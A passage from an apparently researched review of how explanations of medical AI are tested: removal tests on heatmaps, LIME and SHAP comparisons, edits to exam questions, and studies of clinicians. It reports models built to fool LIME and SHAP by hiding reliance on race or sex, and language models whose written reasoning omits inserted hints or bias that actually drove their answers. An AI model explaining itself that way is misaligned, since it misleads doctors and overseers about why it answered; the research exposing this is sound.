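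A demonstration by Hooker and colleagues shows how the two references differ. They generated data with four informative and 12 uninformative features, and removed the uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with ROAR it held until informative features began to be removed. All 16 features shared a source of noise, so the original model could use the 12 uninformative ones as suppressor variables to cancel it. The early fall, which Hooker and colleagues count as an error of the test without retraining, may therefore reflect the model's actual dependence on those features.

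*Identification of critical brain regions for autism diagnosis from fMRI data* used ROAR to compare seven explanation methods. The inputs were correlations between the activity of different brain regions, and the researchers replaced the top-ranked ones with zero, meaning no relationship. Zero is easier to defend as a replacement than a grey square on an X-ray, because a real correlation can be zero.

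*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another problem with retraining. The shape of the removed area can reveal the answer. Suppose a network has to tell whether a lesion is in the left or right breast, and a good heatmap leads us to grey out the lesion. A retrained network can learn to look for the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

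If C is the class, M the shape of the mask and x′ the altered image, the information that remains about the class is

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third term cancels the second if the mask is hard to detect, but is zero if the mask is plainly visible in the image, as when a constant grey replaces the removed pixels. Rong and colleagues trained networks on the masks alone for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Some reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for complete images.

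Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour 1/12. Where removed pixels touch, ROAD solves for their values together. This makes the mask much harder to detect.

ROAD made the results more consistent. Eight methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero with a constant fill and about 0.6 with the new fill. Retraining made little difference to the rankings, which correlated at 0.84 and 0.94 with those from the original network. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

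The smooth fill has a drawback for medical images. If a heatmap highlights only the centre of a pale lung opacity, the surrounding pixels will fill the gap with the same pale grey, and the opacity will still be there. The test would then show no effect even if the model relied on the opacity.

Superficial properties of an attribution map can affect both its ROAR and ROAD scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, applied transformations such as blurring to finished maps. These transformations cannot add information about the model, yet they often improved the ROAR score, and blurrier maps also tended to do better on ROAD. This is probably because removing pixels according to a blurry map takes out whole connected areas, while scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels that carry much the same information. The same effect may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared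 and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects.

### The advantage of methods built on removal

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced their deletion and insertion tests together with an explanation method called RISE, and reported that RISE matched or beat its competitors. RISE makes many copies of an image, darkens random parts of each, and records the model's output for each copy. A pixel's importance is the average output over the copies in which it stayed visible. RISE therefore ranks pixels by their effect in partly hidden images, which is close to what the deletion and insertion curves measure.

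Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make the general argument. Many tests alter a patient's record x slightly to get a new record n, and check how well the attributions I predict the model's new output:

predicted output = m(x) + I · (n − x)

For any set of altered records, some choice of I gives the smallest average error and so scores best on the test. If the error is squared and the alterations are random noise, that choice is LIME. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the best choice becomes the gradient, and with a suitable scheme for replacing features with their averages, it becomes SHAP. An explanation method can therefore score best simply because it alters the data in the same way as the test.

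The advantage is fair if the user wants to know how the model responds to exactly these alterations. But the method's high score is weak evidence about anything else, because masks that distort the model's output will distort both the explanation and the test.

### Attention and occlusion in vision-language models

Removal tests are more informative for explanations not produced by removal, such as attention maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested several vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, on chest X-rays. They divided each X-ray into a grid of 256 patches, replaced one patch at a time with mid-grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. They compared the resulting occlusion map with the model's attention to each patch.

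If attention showed what drove the answer, the two maps should be strongly correlated. The rank correlation was −0.098 for the base version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, and −0.050 and −0.168 for two fine-tuned versions. For Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, it was −0.117. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so occlusion had almost no effect on its answers.

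Attention seems to be almost useless for predicting the effect of hiding a patch. The negative correlations are too weak to show that the models attend to the wrong places, and on a second collection of X-rays the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive (0.053 to 0.061). Integrated gradients did no better on the first collection, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 when the researchers ignored the direction of each effect. Even RISE, which works by removal, had a correlation of about 0.01, because the models hardly reacted to its random masks.

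Hiding one patch at a time also has the weakness of the heart-failure example. An enlarged heart covers many patches, so hiding one may change nothing even if the model relies on the heart. Sadanandan and Behzadan filled hidden patches with mid-grey in most of their tests, and none of the other fills they tried produced a positive correlation.

Their comparison with two ordinary X-ray classifiers is less decisive than it first appears. The vision-language models' maps had at most 22% of their attribution inside the radiologists' masks, but the Grad-CAM maps of one classifier, a DenseNet, had only 20.9%. On the insertion test, the DenseNet's maps beat a random order by just 0.024 (0.690 against 0.666). This difference was statistically clear, but the largest difference for the vision-language models was the same size. The researchers report occlusion correlations only for the vision-language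 models, so it is unknown whether a good classifier heatmap would have passed that part of the audit.

Removal can also test a model that produces no heatmap. CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, does not expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the area that radiologists had boxed and compared the effect with that of hiding a random area of the same size. On one collection, hiding the boxed area had hardly more effect than hiding the random one (a difference of 0.038, within the margin of error). On another, the difference was much larger, at 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blur. The larger effect with blur makes it unlikely that the grey fill itself caused the result.

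### Patient records

In a table of lab values, removing a feature usually means replacing it with the average or adding random noise, which can produce combinations that no patient has. Many comparisons of methods for tables therefore use other measures, although the names of these measures can be confusing. In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) compared five approaches on four datasets, covering Caesarean sections, diabetic retinopathy, breast cancer and early diabetes. They applied LIME, SHAP and Anchors to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They also examined two models that provide their own explanations: an explainable boosting machine, a type of generalised additive model, and TabNet, a neural network that selects features for each patient.

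Fidelity here measures how closely an explanation reproduces the model's predicted probability. SHAP scored a perfect 1.000 on every dataset, but Qureshi and colleagues point out that this was guaranteed because SHAP values always add up to the prediction. An explanation that credited the whole prediction to the patient's age would also score 1.000. LIME's lower scores, 0.791 to 0.890, are more informative. On the retinopathy data, LIME's approximation agreed with the forest's yes-or-no prediction for only 54% of patients, so its explanations of those predictions deserve little trust.

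LIME and SHAP also disagreed about which features mattered most. The average rank correlation between their top features was 0.66 for early diabetes, 0.46 for Caesarean sections, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for retinopathy. Both were explaining the same forest, so a clinician's impression of it could depend heavily on the choice of method.

Anchors gives a rule instead of scores, such as "age over 45 and BMI over 30". The rule's precision is the share of patients meeting it for whom the model makes the same prediction. This resembles a removal test in reverse, since the named features stay within limits while the others vary. For breast cancer, rules with about two conditions had a precision of 0.99 and covered 22% of patients. For retinopathy, rules needed 11 conditions on average to reach a precision of 0.91 and covered only 2% of patients, so they described little more than the individual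 patient.

The models with built-in explanations need no approximation, but a short explanation is of little use if the model is inaccurate. TabNet often used few features, yet it was right for only 43% of the breast cancer cases and 40% of the early diabetes cases. The boosting machine was right for 98% and 97%, but its explanations involved many more features.

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE, a test for tabular data that never alters a record. For each patient, it takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the k other patients most similar on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output for the patient from the model's outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of patients for whom this prediction is right. If the explanation identifies the features that matter, patients who are alike on them should get the same output.

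Their illustration has two features and four clusters of cases, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts yes whenever the first feature is positive. For a case at (2, 2), the cases with the closest values of the first feature all get a yes prediction, so an explanation that ranks this feature first scores about 1. The cases with the closest values of the second feature get a mixture of yes and no predictions, so ranking it first scores about 0.5. A test that adds a little noise to the top-ranked feature cannot distinguish the two explanations, because small changes to either feature leave the prediction unchanged.

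AXE also works on the heart-failure example. The model assigns a high risk to every patient with fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, so either finding predicts the output, and AXE identifies both.

Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on models built to fool LIME or SHAP. These models based their decisions on sex or race, but behaved differently on artificial inputs so that LIME or SHAP would report a harmless feature instead. In ten comparisons on credit and criminal-justice data, AXE always scored the accurate explanation above the false one. A test that alters the most important feature did so in seven of the ten, and a test that alters the least important feature did so in three.

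AXE has a different weakness, because a feature can predict the model's output even when the model doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues' mortality model used waist circumference but not BMI. AXE could still reward an explanation that ranks BMI highly, because people with similar BMIs tend to have similar waists and so similar predictions. A removal test would avoid this mistake, since changing the BMI in the record doesn't change the prediction.

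## Editing case descriptions to test explanations written by language models

A large language model can explain its answer in words, such as "the raised troponin suggests infarction" (troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood). This explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. As with a heatmap, there is no known right explanation to compare it with, because nobody has a list of the facts that led to the answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) note in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that outsiders can often only send these models text and read the reply, so they cannot calculate gradients.

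When the right explanation is unknown, researchers can change one fact in the case description, ask the model again, and compare the effect on the answer with the facts that the explanation cited. The measured effect substitutes for a reference explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of language models in general, collected both written explanations of model behaviour and the results of such edits. It used only the edit results to score claims, because many of the written explanations were compelling but probably partly wrong.

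### One vignette and three edits

Suppose a 58-year-old man has had chest pain for two hours, the pain spreads to his left arm, and his troponin is raised. We ask a model 100 times whether he is having a heart attack, and it answers yes 90 times. We then edit one fact at a time and ask another 100 times after each edit. The table shows invented results.

| Edit | "Yes" answers after the edit | Effect | Explanations citing the fact |
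|---|---|---|---|
| Change the man to a woman | 50 | 0.51 | 0% |
| Remove the pain in the arm | 60 | 0.31 | 80% |
| Change the troponin to normal | 88 | 0.002 | 100% |

The patient's sex has the largest effect, but no explanation mentions it. Every explanation cites the troponin result, which has almost no effect. A physician who read these explanations would think that the model relied on the blood test and treated men and women alike.

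The effect has the same formula as the measure of missingness bias, Σ q log(q / p), but p and q are now the shares of each answer before and after the edit. The correlation between the last two columns can serve as a faithfulness score. It would be close to 1 if the explanations cited the facts in proportion to their effects, but here it is about −0.9.

The score does not depend on whether an effect is medically reasonable. Sex can legitimately change the probability of a disease, and the explanations would have been more faithful if they had included this effect. The test covers only the reasons for the current answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes knowing these reasons from knowing which realistic change would make another answer more appropriate, and a model may be good at only one of these.

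### Effects and citations in medical exam questions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed this score and applied it to 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Each question described a patient and asked about diagnosis or treatment. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A second language model, also GPT-4o, listed the facts in each question, about ten on average, and rewrote the question once for each fact, leaving that fact out. It also judged which facts each explanation cited. The researchers removed clinical facts rather than changing them, because the significance of a changed value can be hard to assess. They collected 50 answers to each version. To reduce the influence of chance, they estimated all the effects together, assuming that facts of the same kind, such as clinical tests, have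 effects of similar size.

The faithfulness scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. With so few questions, the uncertainty is large (the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 0.18 to 0.77), so the true order of the models could easily be different. Clinical tests tended to have large effects, but the explanations cited some tests often and others rarely. The patient's age, sex and other demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and these models' explanations seldom cited those details.

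One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She has anorexia and low blood pressure, is alert and oriented, calls herself fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Claude usually chose cognitive-behavioural therapy for her long-term treatment. Without the words "alert and oriented", its most frequent answer became in-patient psychiatric care. This fact had the largest effect of all (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

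The change of answer is defensible, since an alert patient may be less likely to need in-patient care. But a doctor who read the explanations would wrongly conclude that her mental state had not affected the answer. In another case, the patient's living conditions had by far the largest effect on Claude's answer, but 84% of its explanations left them out.

On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, the method found some explanations that concealed bias and others that concealed what was probably the effect of safety training. The GPT models declined to choose between a rich man and a poor man, and their explanations cited the ambiguity of the question, but the models often made a choice after an edit removed the references to wealth.

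### Correlated facts and implausible patients

In the anorexia case, removing the word "anorexic" had almost no effect on any of the models, although the question is about treating the patient's eating disorder. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer the disorder from her refusal of food and her belief that she was fat. Removing one fact at a time underestimates the effect of any fact that the rest of the case implies. Matton and colleagues proposed removing related facts together but had not yet tried it.

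Replacing the fact would block the inference, but it can create a patient who makes no sense. If an edit changes a pregnant woman's age from 28 to 80, the model may change its answer because the case is absurd rather than because of her age.

The second model also makes mistakes. Matton and colleagues checked 50 of its edited medical questions by hand and found faults in 10%. One edit that should have removed only the vital signs also deleted the body mass index. Another removed the ultrasound finding of a mass but left the question "This adnexal mass is most likely derived from which of the following cell types?", which still refers to the mass.

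Even a clean edit can have an effect that is easy to misread. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), removing irrelevant information about the skin from hernia cases could make a model favour hernia more strongly. This happened because the skin information had strengthened the competing skin and allergy diagnoses, not because it was evidence against a hernia.

### When the answer stays the same

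In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 MedQA questions. They then edited each question to remove the concepts cited in the model's explanation, one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The rate was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. They interpret this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and add plausible reasons afterwards.

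However, an exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis. As in the earlier heart-failure example, a model may use two findings and keep its answer when either one is missing. The removals changed fewer answers on easy questions than on hard ones, as we would expect if easy questions contain more redundant clues.

The score also counts changes of answer that would have happened without an edit. When Bolla and colleagues repeated the unedited questions ten times, the models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%, and less consistent answers had higher faithfulness scores. A model that guessed at random would score well. Some removals are also hard to interpret. In their worked example, a model cites DiGeorge syndrome as a reason, but the syndrome's name does not appear in the case, so it is unclear what the edit removed.

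Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found even fewer changes with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had each model quote the passage behind each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one passage at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they turned right answers wrong, but ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct.

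In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning as well as the answer, because an unchanged answer is ambiguous. Their edits negated a finding, reversed its severity, or changed the patient's age or sex. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer is therefore usually acceptable, but reasoning that follows the case should still reflect the new fact.

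Across 11 models whose reasoning was available, 72.9% of the edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning. For instance, when an edit changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", one model still discussed the acute form and gave the same drug as its answer. A model could take a new fact into account without repeating it, so this figure alone does not prove that the models ignored the edits.

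The team also altered the reasoning, by cutting it short or deleting a step, and let the models continue. Accuracy hardly changed, but the models could still see the question and may have solved it again. Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not determine the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, which means that it misdescribes what did determine the answer. All 11 models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that clinicians are likely to use.

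### Inserting hints into medical questions

Researchers can also add medically irrelevant information to the case. In a hint-insertion test, they add a clue pointing to a wrong option, much like planting a marker on an X-ray. If the model switches its answer to that option, they know the clue caused the switch and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA questions. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 switched to the hinted answer in 72% of cases, Claude in 77% and Gemini in 82%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that the answer came from the hint.

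Another, subtler cue placed the correct answer at position B in all the example questions. The models chose a wrong option B only 1% to 2% of the time, and no explanation mentioned the position. A hint test is informative only if the hint influences the answers, and this one did not, so the explanations did not fail by leaving it out.

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, an appeal to clinical guidelines and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. QwQ-32B's acknowledgement score reached 84%, while GPT-4o's was between 20% and 30%. References to an earlier answer rarely changed the models' answers, but the average acknowledgement score for these hints was below 10%.

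*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because every explanation leaves something out and the reasons it does give may still have contributed to the answer. But such an explanation is of little help to a doctor if it omits the influence that made the answer wrong. A model that reports an explicit hint may also omit an ordinary clinical fact, such as the patient's mental state in the anorexia case. *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions earlier work that distinguishes faithfulness about inserted hints from faithfulness in general reasoning.

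### Written explanations of a chest X-ray classifier

Sometimes one model writes the explanation for another model's prediction. In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) built a text generator that explains the predictions of a DenseNet-121 chest X-ray classifier. The classifier predicts both diagnoses, such as pneumonia, and signs that can support them, such as a lung opacity.

During training, another network turns each written explanation back into an image and passes it to the classifier. The generator learns to write explanations whose images produce the same diagnosis as the original X-ray and similar signals inside the classifier. It also learns radiologists' style from as few as five real explanations per diagnosis.

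A program scores each explanation by comparing the signs mentioned in the explanation with the signs the classifier predicted. It does not use the signs in the radiologist's report, because a faithful explanation has to reflect the classifier's reasons. If the radiologist saw an opacity but the classifier did not predict one, an explanation that cites the opacity wrongly attributes the radiologist's reason for the diagnosis to the classifier. Comparing the explanation with the report would reward this mistake. Using the classifier's predicted signs also makes it possible to score explanations of wrong predictions, which no radiologist would have justified in a report.

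The scores were low. Out of a possible 100, WeNLEX scored 9.4 when it explained a finished classifier and 10.6 when the two were trained together. An earlier method that learned directly from radiologists' explanations scored 10.4. Even a high score would not have shown that the explanations reflected the classifier's reasoning, because the generator receives the classifier's predicted signs as input and could repeat them. A classifier that predicts both an opacity and pneumonia has not necessarily inferred one from the other.

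Rio-Torto and colleagues therefore also ran a removal test. They used CheXagent, a vision-language model, to locate the area that the text described, then hid that area. This changed the decision in 91% of cases for the finished classifier and 96% for the jointly trained one. The earlier method had the highest figure, 98%. They did not test randomly placed masks for comparison, so the masking itself may have caused some of the changes.

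### Language models as judges of explanations

Most of these studies use a language model or a simple program to decide what an explanation cited. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much this choice matters, using general knowledge and science questions. It compared three methods of deciding whether the reasoning acknowledged an inserted hint, across 10,276 answers that had changed to match the hint. The share counted as faithful was 74.4% with a search for set phrases, 82.6% with that search plus a panel of three language models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

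The gap was widest for hints that appealed to the user's opinion, at 97% for the search with the panel and 54% for Claude. The search and panel mostly checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, while Claude judged whether the reasoning treated it as a reason for the answer. The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first of 12 under one judge and seventh under another. Afolabi and colleagues searched for set phrases and Ji and colleagues used a language model, so their acknowledgement rates are not directly comparable.

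*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, reports that language models used as judges agree moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but that agreement varies widely with the task, scoring instructions and model. Agreement can be very high for narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a language model judged, among other things, whether a clinician's argument had changed another model's diagnosis. An experienced clinician checked its judgements and found that at least 95% of the positive ones were right.

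Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians to rate answers to patients' questions. The paper calls the results ratings of faithfulness, but the physicians scored qualities they could judge by reading the answer, such as medical accuracy, completeness and potential harm. These ratings don't show which facts in the case produced the answer. To find that out, someone still has to edit the case and ask the model again.

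## Studies at new hospitals and with clinicians

A hospital may care more about whether a heatmap helps someone catch a wrong prediction than about whether it describes the classifier correctly. Developers often offer heatmaps as a safeguard, claiming that radiologists will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of an X-ray and overrule it. Researchers can test that claim without a reference explanation. They only need patients with known diagnoses, so they can tell which predictions were wrong.

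### Heatmaps as a warning of wrong predictions

Chapagai and colleagues ran this test on 25,554 chest X-rays from three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital in California, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Their two models, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, were trained on NIH images to detect 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a pneumothorax. Each X-ray and finding pair counted as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. A model flagged a finding when its predicted probability exceeded a threshold chosen on NIH data. Depending on the model and the site, 47% to 66% of the flags were wrong.

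To turn each heatmap into a number, the team calculated its anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

Enrichment is the share of a map's attribution that falls inside the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers 60% of the image and 90% of the attribution falls inside it, the enrichment is 1.5. A map with attribution spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently.

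If sensible-looking maps accompany correct predictions, correct flags should have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The table gives the AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is the distance between the model's output and its threshold.

| Site | DenseNet: confidence | DenseNet: enrichment | Transformer: confidence | Transformer: enrichment |
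|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.660 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.656 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.681 | 0.522 |

The enrichment of the Grad-CAM maps was clearly informative only for the DenseNet in Hanoi, and confidence did better even there.

The team tested whether enrichment, though a weak signal alone, could improve an error detector built from stronger ones: the model's confidence and how closely its predictions for an X-ray and the mirror image agreed. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment. Including enrichment changed the AUC for wrong flags by between −0.023 and +0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

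The maps were also poor at locating the findings. The DenseNet's maps had the hit rate of 0.575 mentioned earlier and the transformer's had 0.381, compared with 0.888 for radiologists. Both models had nevertheless passed the weight-randomisation test.

### Why the result reversed between hospitals

At the NIH, among the DenseNet's flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often correct, so the detector did worse with enrichment than without it. Enrichment calculated from LIME and SHAP also became more informative in Hanoi, which suggests that the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

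Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. At the NIH, the DenseNet's median enrichment was 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart and 1.44 for flags of infiltration, a vague shadowing of the lung. If most heart flags at one hospital are right and most infiltration flags are wrong, high enrichment will go with correct flags overall, even if it doesn't help tell right heart flags from wrong ones. At a hospital where infiltration flags are more reliable than heart flags, the relation will reverse. When Chapagai and colleagues examined each finding separately, the median AUC of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

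A hospital could refit the detector on its own labelled cases. In Hanoi, refitting gave enrichment a positive weight but did not clearly improve the detection of wrong flags. It did help identify findings the models had missed, raising the AUC by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four comparisons at the new sites. Chapagai and colleagues think that a hospital should use its labelled cases to reset the thresholds instead. With the NIH threshold, the DenseNet detected 42.4% of oedema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients well, with an AUC of 0.83.

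*A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* had already found a reversal of this kind in a system that grades surgeons' skill from video. It compared how reliable the system's explanations were for surgeons operating on prostate glands of different sizes. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the explanations were more reliable for one group (0.54 against 0.47, where higher is better). At a second hospital they were equally reliable for both groups, and at a third they were more reliable for the other group (0.63 against 0.58).

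### What a class activation map adds to the score

There is a mathematical reason to expect little new information from heatmaps of networks like the DenseNet. The last step of such a network averages each feature map Aᵏ over the image, multiplies the averages by weights wₖ, and adds a constant b:

score = b + Σₖ wₖ × average(Aᵏ)

A class activation map applies the same weights before the averaging, so its value at each position is M = Σₖ wₖAᵏ. Averaging M over the image therefore gives

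average(M) = score − b

On these networks, Grad-CAM is the same map on a different scale, with negative values set to zero.

If a map has four cells with values 5, 2, 1 and 0, and b is −0.5, then the average is 2 and the score is 1.5. Anyone who knows the score and b already knows the sum of the map's values.

But the score does not determine where those values lie. If the first two cells cover the chest, they hold 7/8 of the attribution in half of the image, and the enrichment is 1.75. If we reverse the order of the values, the enrichment drops to 0.25 and the score is still 1.5. So enrichment could have revealed errors that the score did not. For real flags, enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence, with correlations no stronger than 0.15, but it was also almost unrelated to whether the flag was right. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence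 usually lies in the chest too. Enrichment was no more useful for the transformer, which has no final averaging step, so the identity cannot be the whole explanation.

The study has several weaknesses. The NIH labels came from radiologists' reports, so some of the "wrong" flags there were probably real findings missing from the labels. The labels at the other sites were more reliable because panels of radiologists had agreed on them. Enrichment is a crude summary because it treats the whole chest as one target. A map that highlights the left lung for a pneumothorax on the right gets full credit, although a radiologist would spot the mistake. Other summaries, such as how much different explanation methods disagree, might work better. Chapagai and colleagues also did not ask radiologists to use the maps.

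### A randomised study with a biased model

Experiments with clinicians address that last gap. Some clinicians already rely on heatmaps. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one radiologist said the heatmap boosts his confidence "because I can see what it saw".

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Their participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

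Participants saw two cases without AI, which served as a baseline. They saw six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had systematically biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to also see image-based explanations of the predictions and 231 to see the predictions without them. Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

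| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2), and clinicians who saw them still did much worse than they had without any AI. The study does not rule out a substantial benefit from the explanations, because a recovery of 7.2 points would have undone nearly two thirds of the harm.

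The biased predictions caused the 9.1-point drop, and the drop was larger without explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which favours verifying a model's outputs over explaining them, still cites the figure as evidence against explanations.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. They found that 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, but half of the participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

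### Reader studies in which explanations helped

Other experiments have reported clear benefits, but their designs often make it hard to tell what the explanation contributed. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. They had read every scan without heatmaps first, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made participants more willing to agree with the AI would have improved their accuracy.

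A better design also measures how well clinicians do with the AI's prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review still counts this study among the 23 of 34 that found a positive effect on clinical decisions, so that total overstates the evidence for explanations themselves.

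*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports less favourable results. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with unexplained AI.

Few studies test what happens when the AI is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies with clinicians, and only six explicitly measured whether explanations reduce uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two studies that found the opposite, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases it had misclassified. Most of the 51 studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians.

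### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

Written explanations have some of the more encouraging results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning to a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw just the diagnosis.

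The team also checked whether each diagnosis and explanation was medically correct, then counted how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. Where GPT-4 gave a list of diagnoses, the table uses its first choice.

| GPT-4's output | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
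| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's errors. The comparison with the list fits this conclusion, because radiologists followed the list far too often when its first choice was wrong. But the conclusion does not fit the comparison with the bare diagnosis, where both groups followed about 30% of the diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation. Radiologists also did not become more cautious when a right diagnosis came with wrong step-by-step reasoning.

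Part of the advantage may come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, a difference of one case. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained in a regression that adjusted for this. But when the team kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. With 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

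### Insulin doses and deliberately faulty explanations

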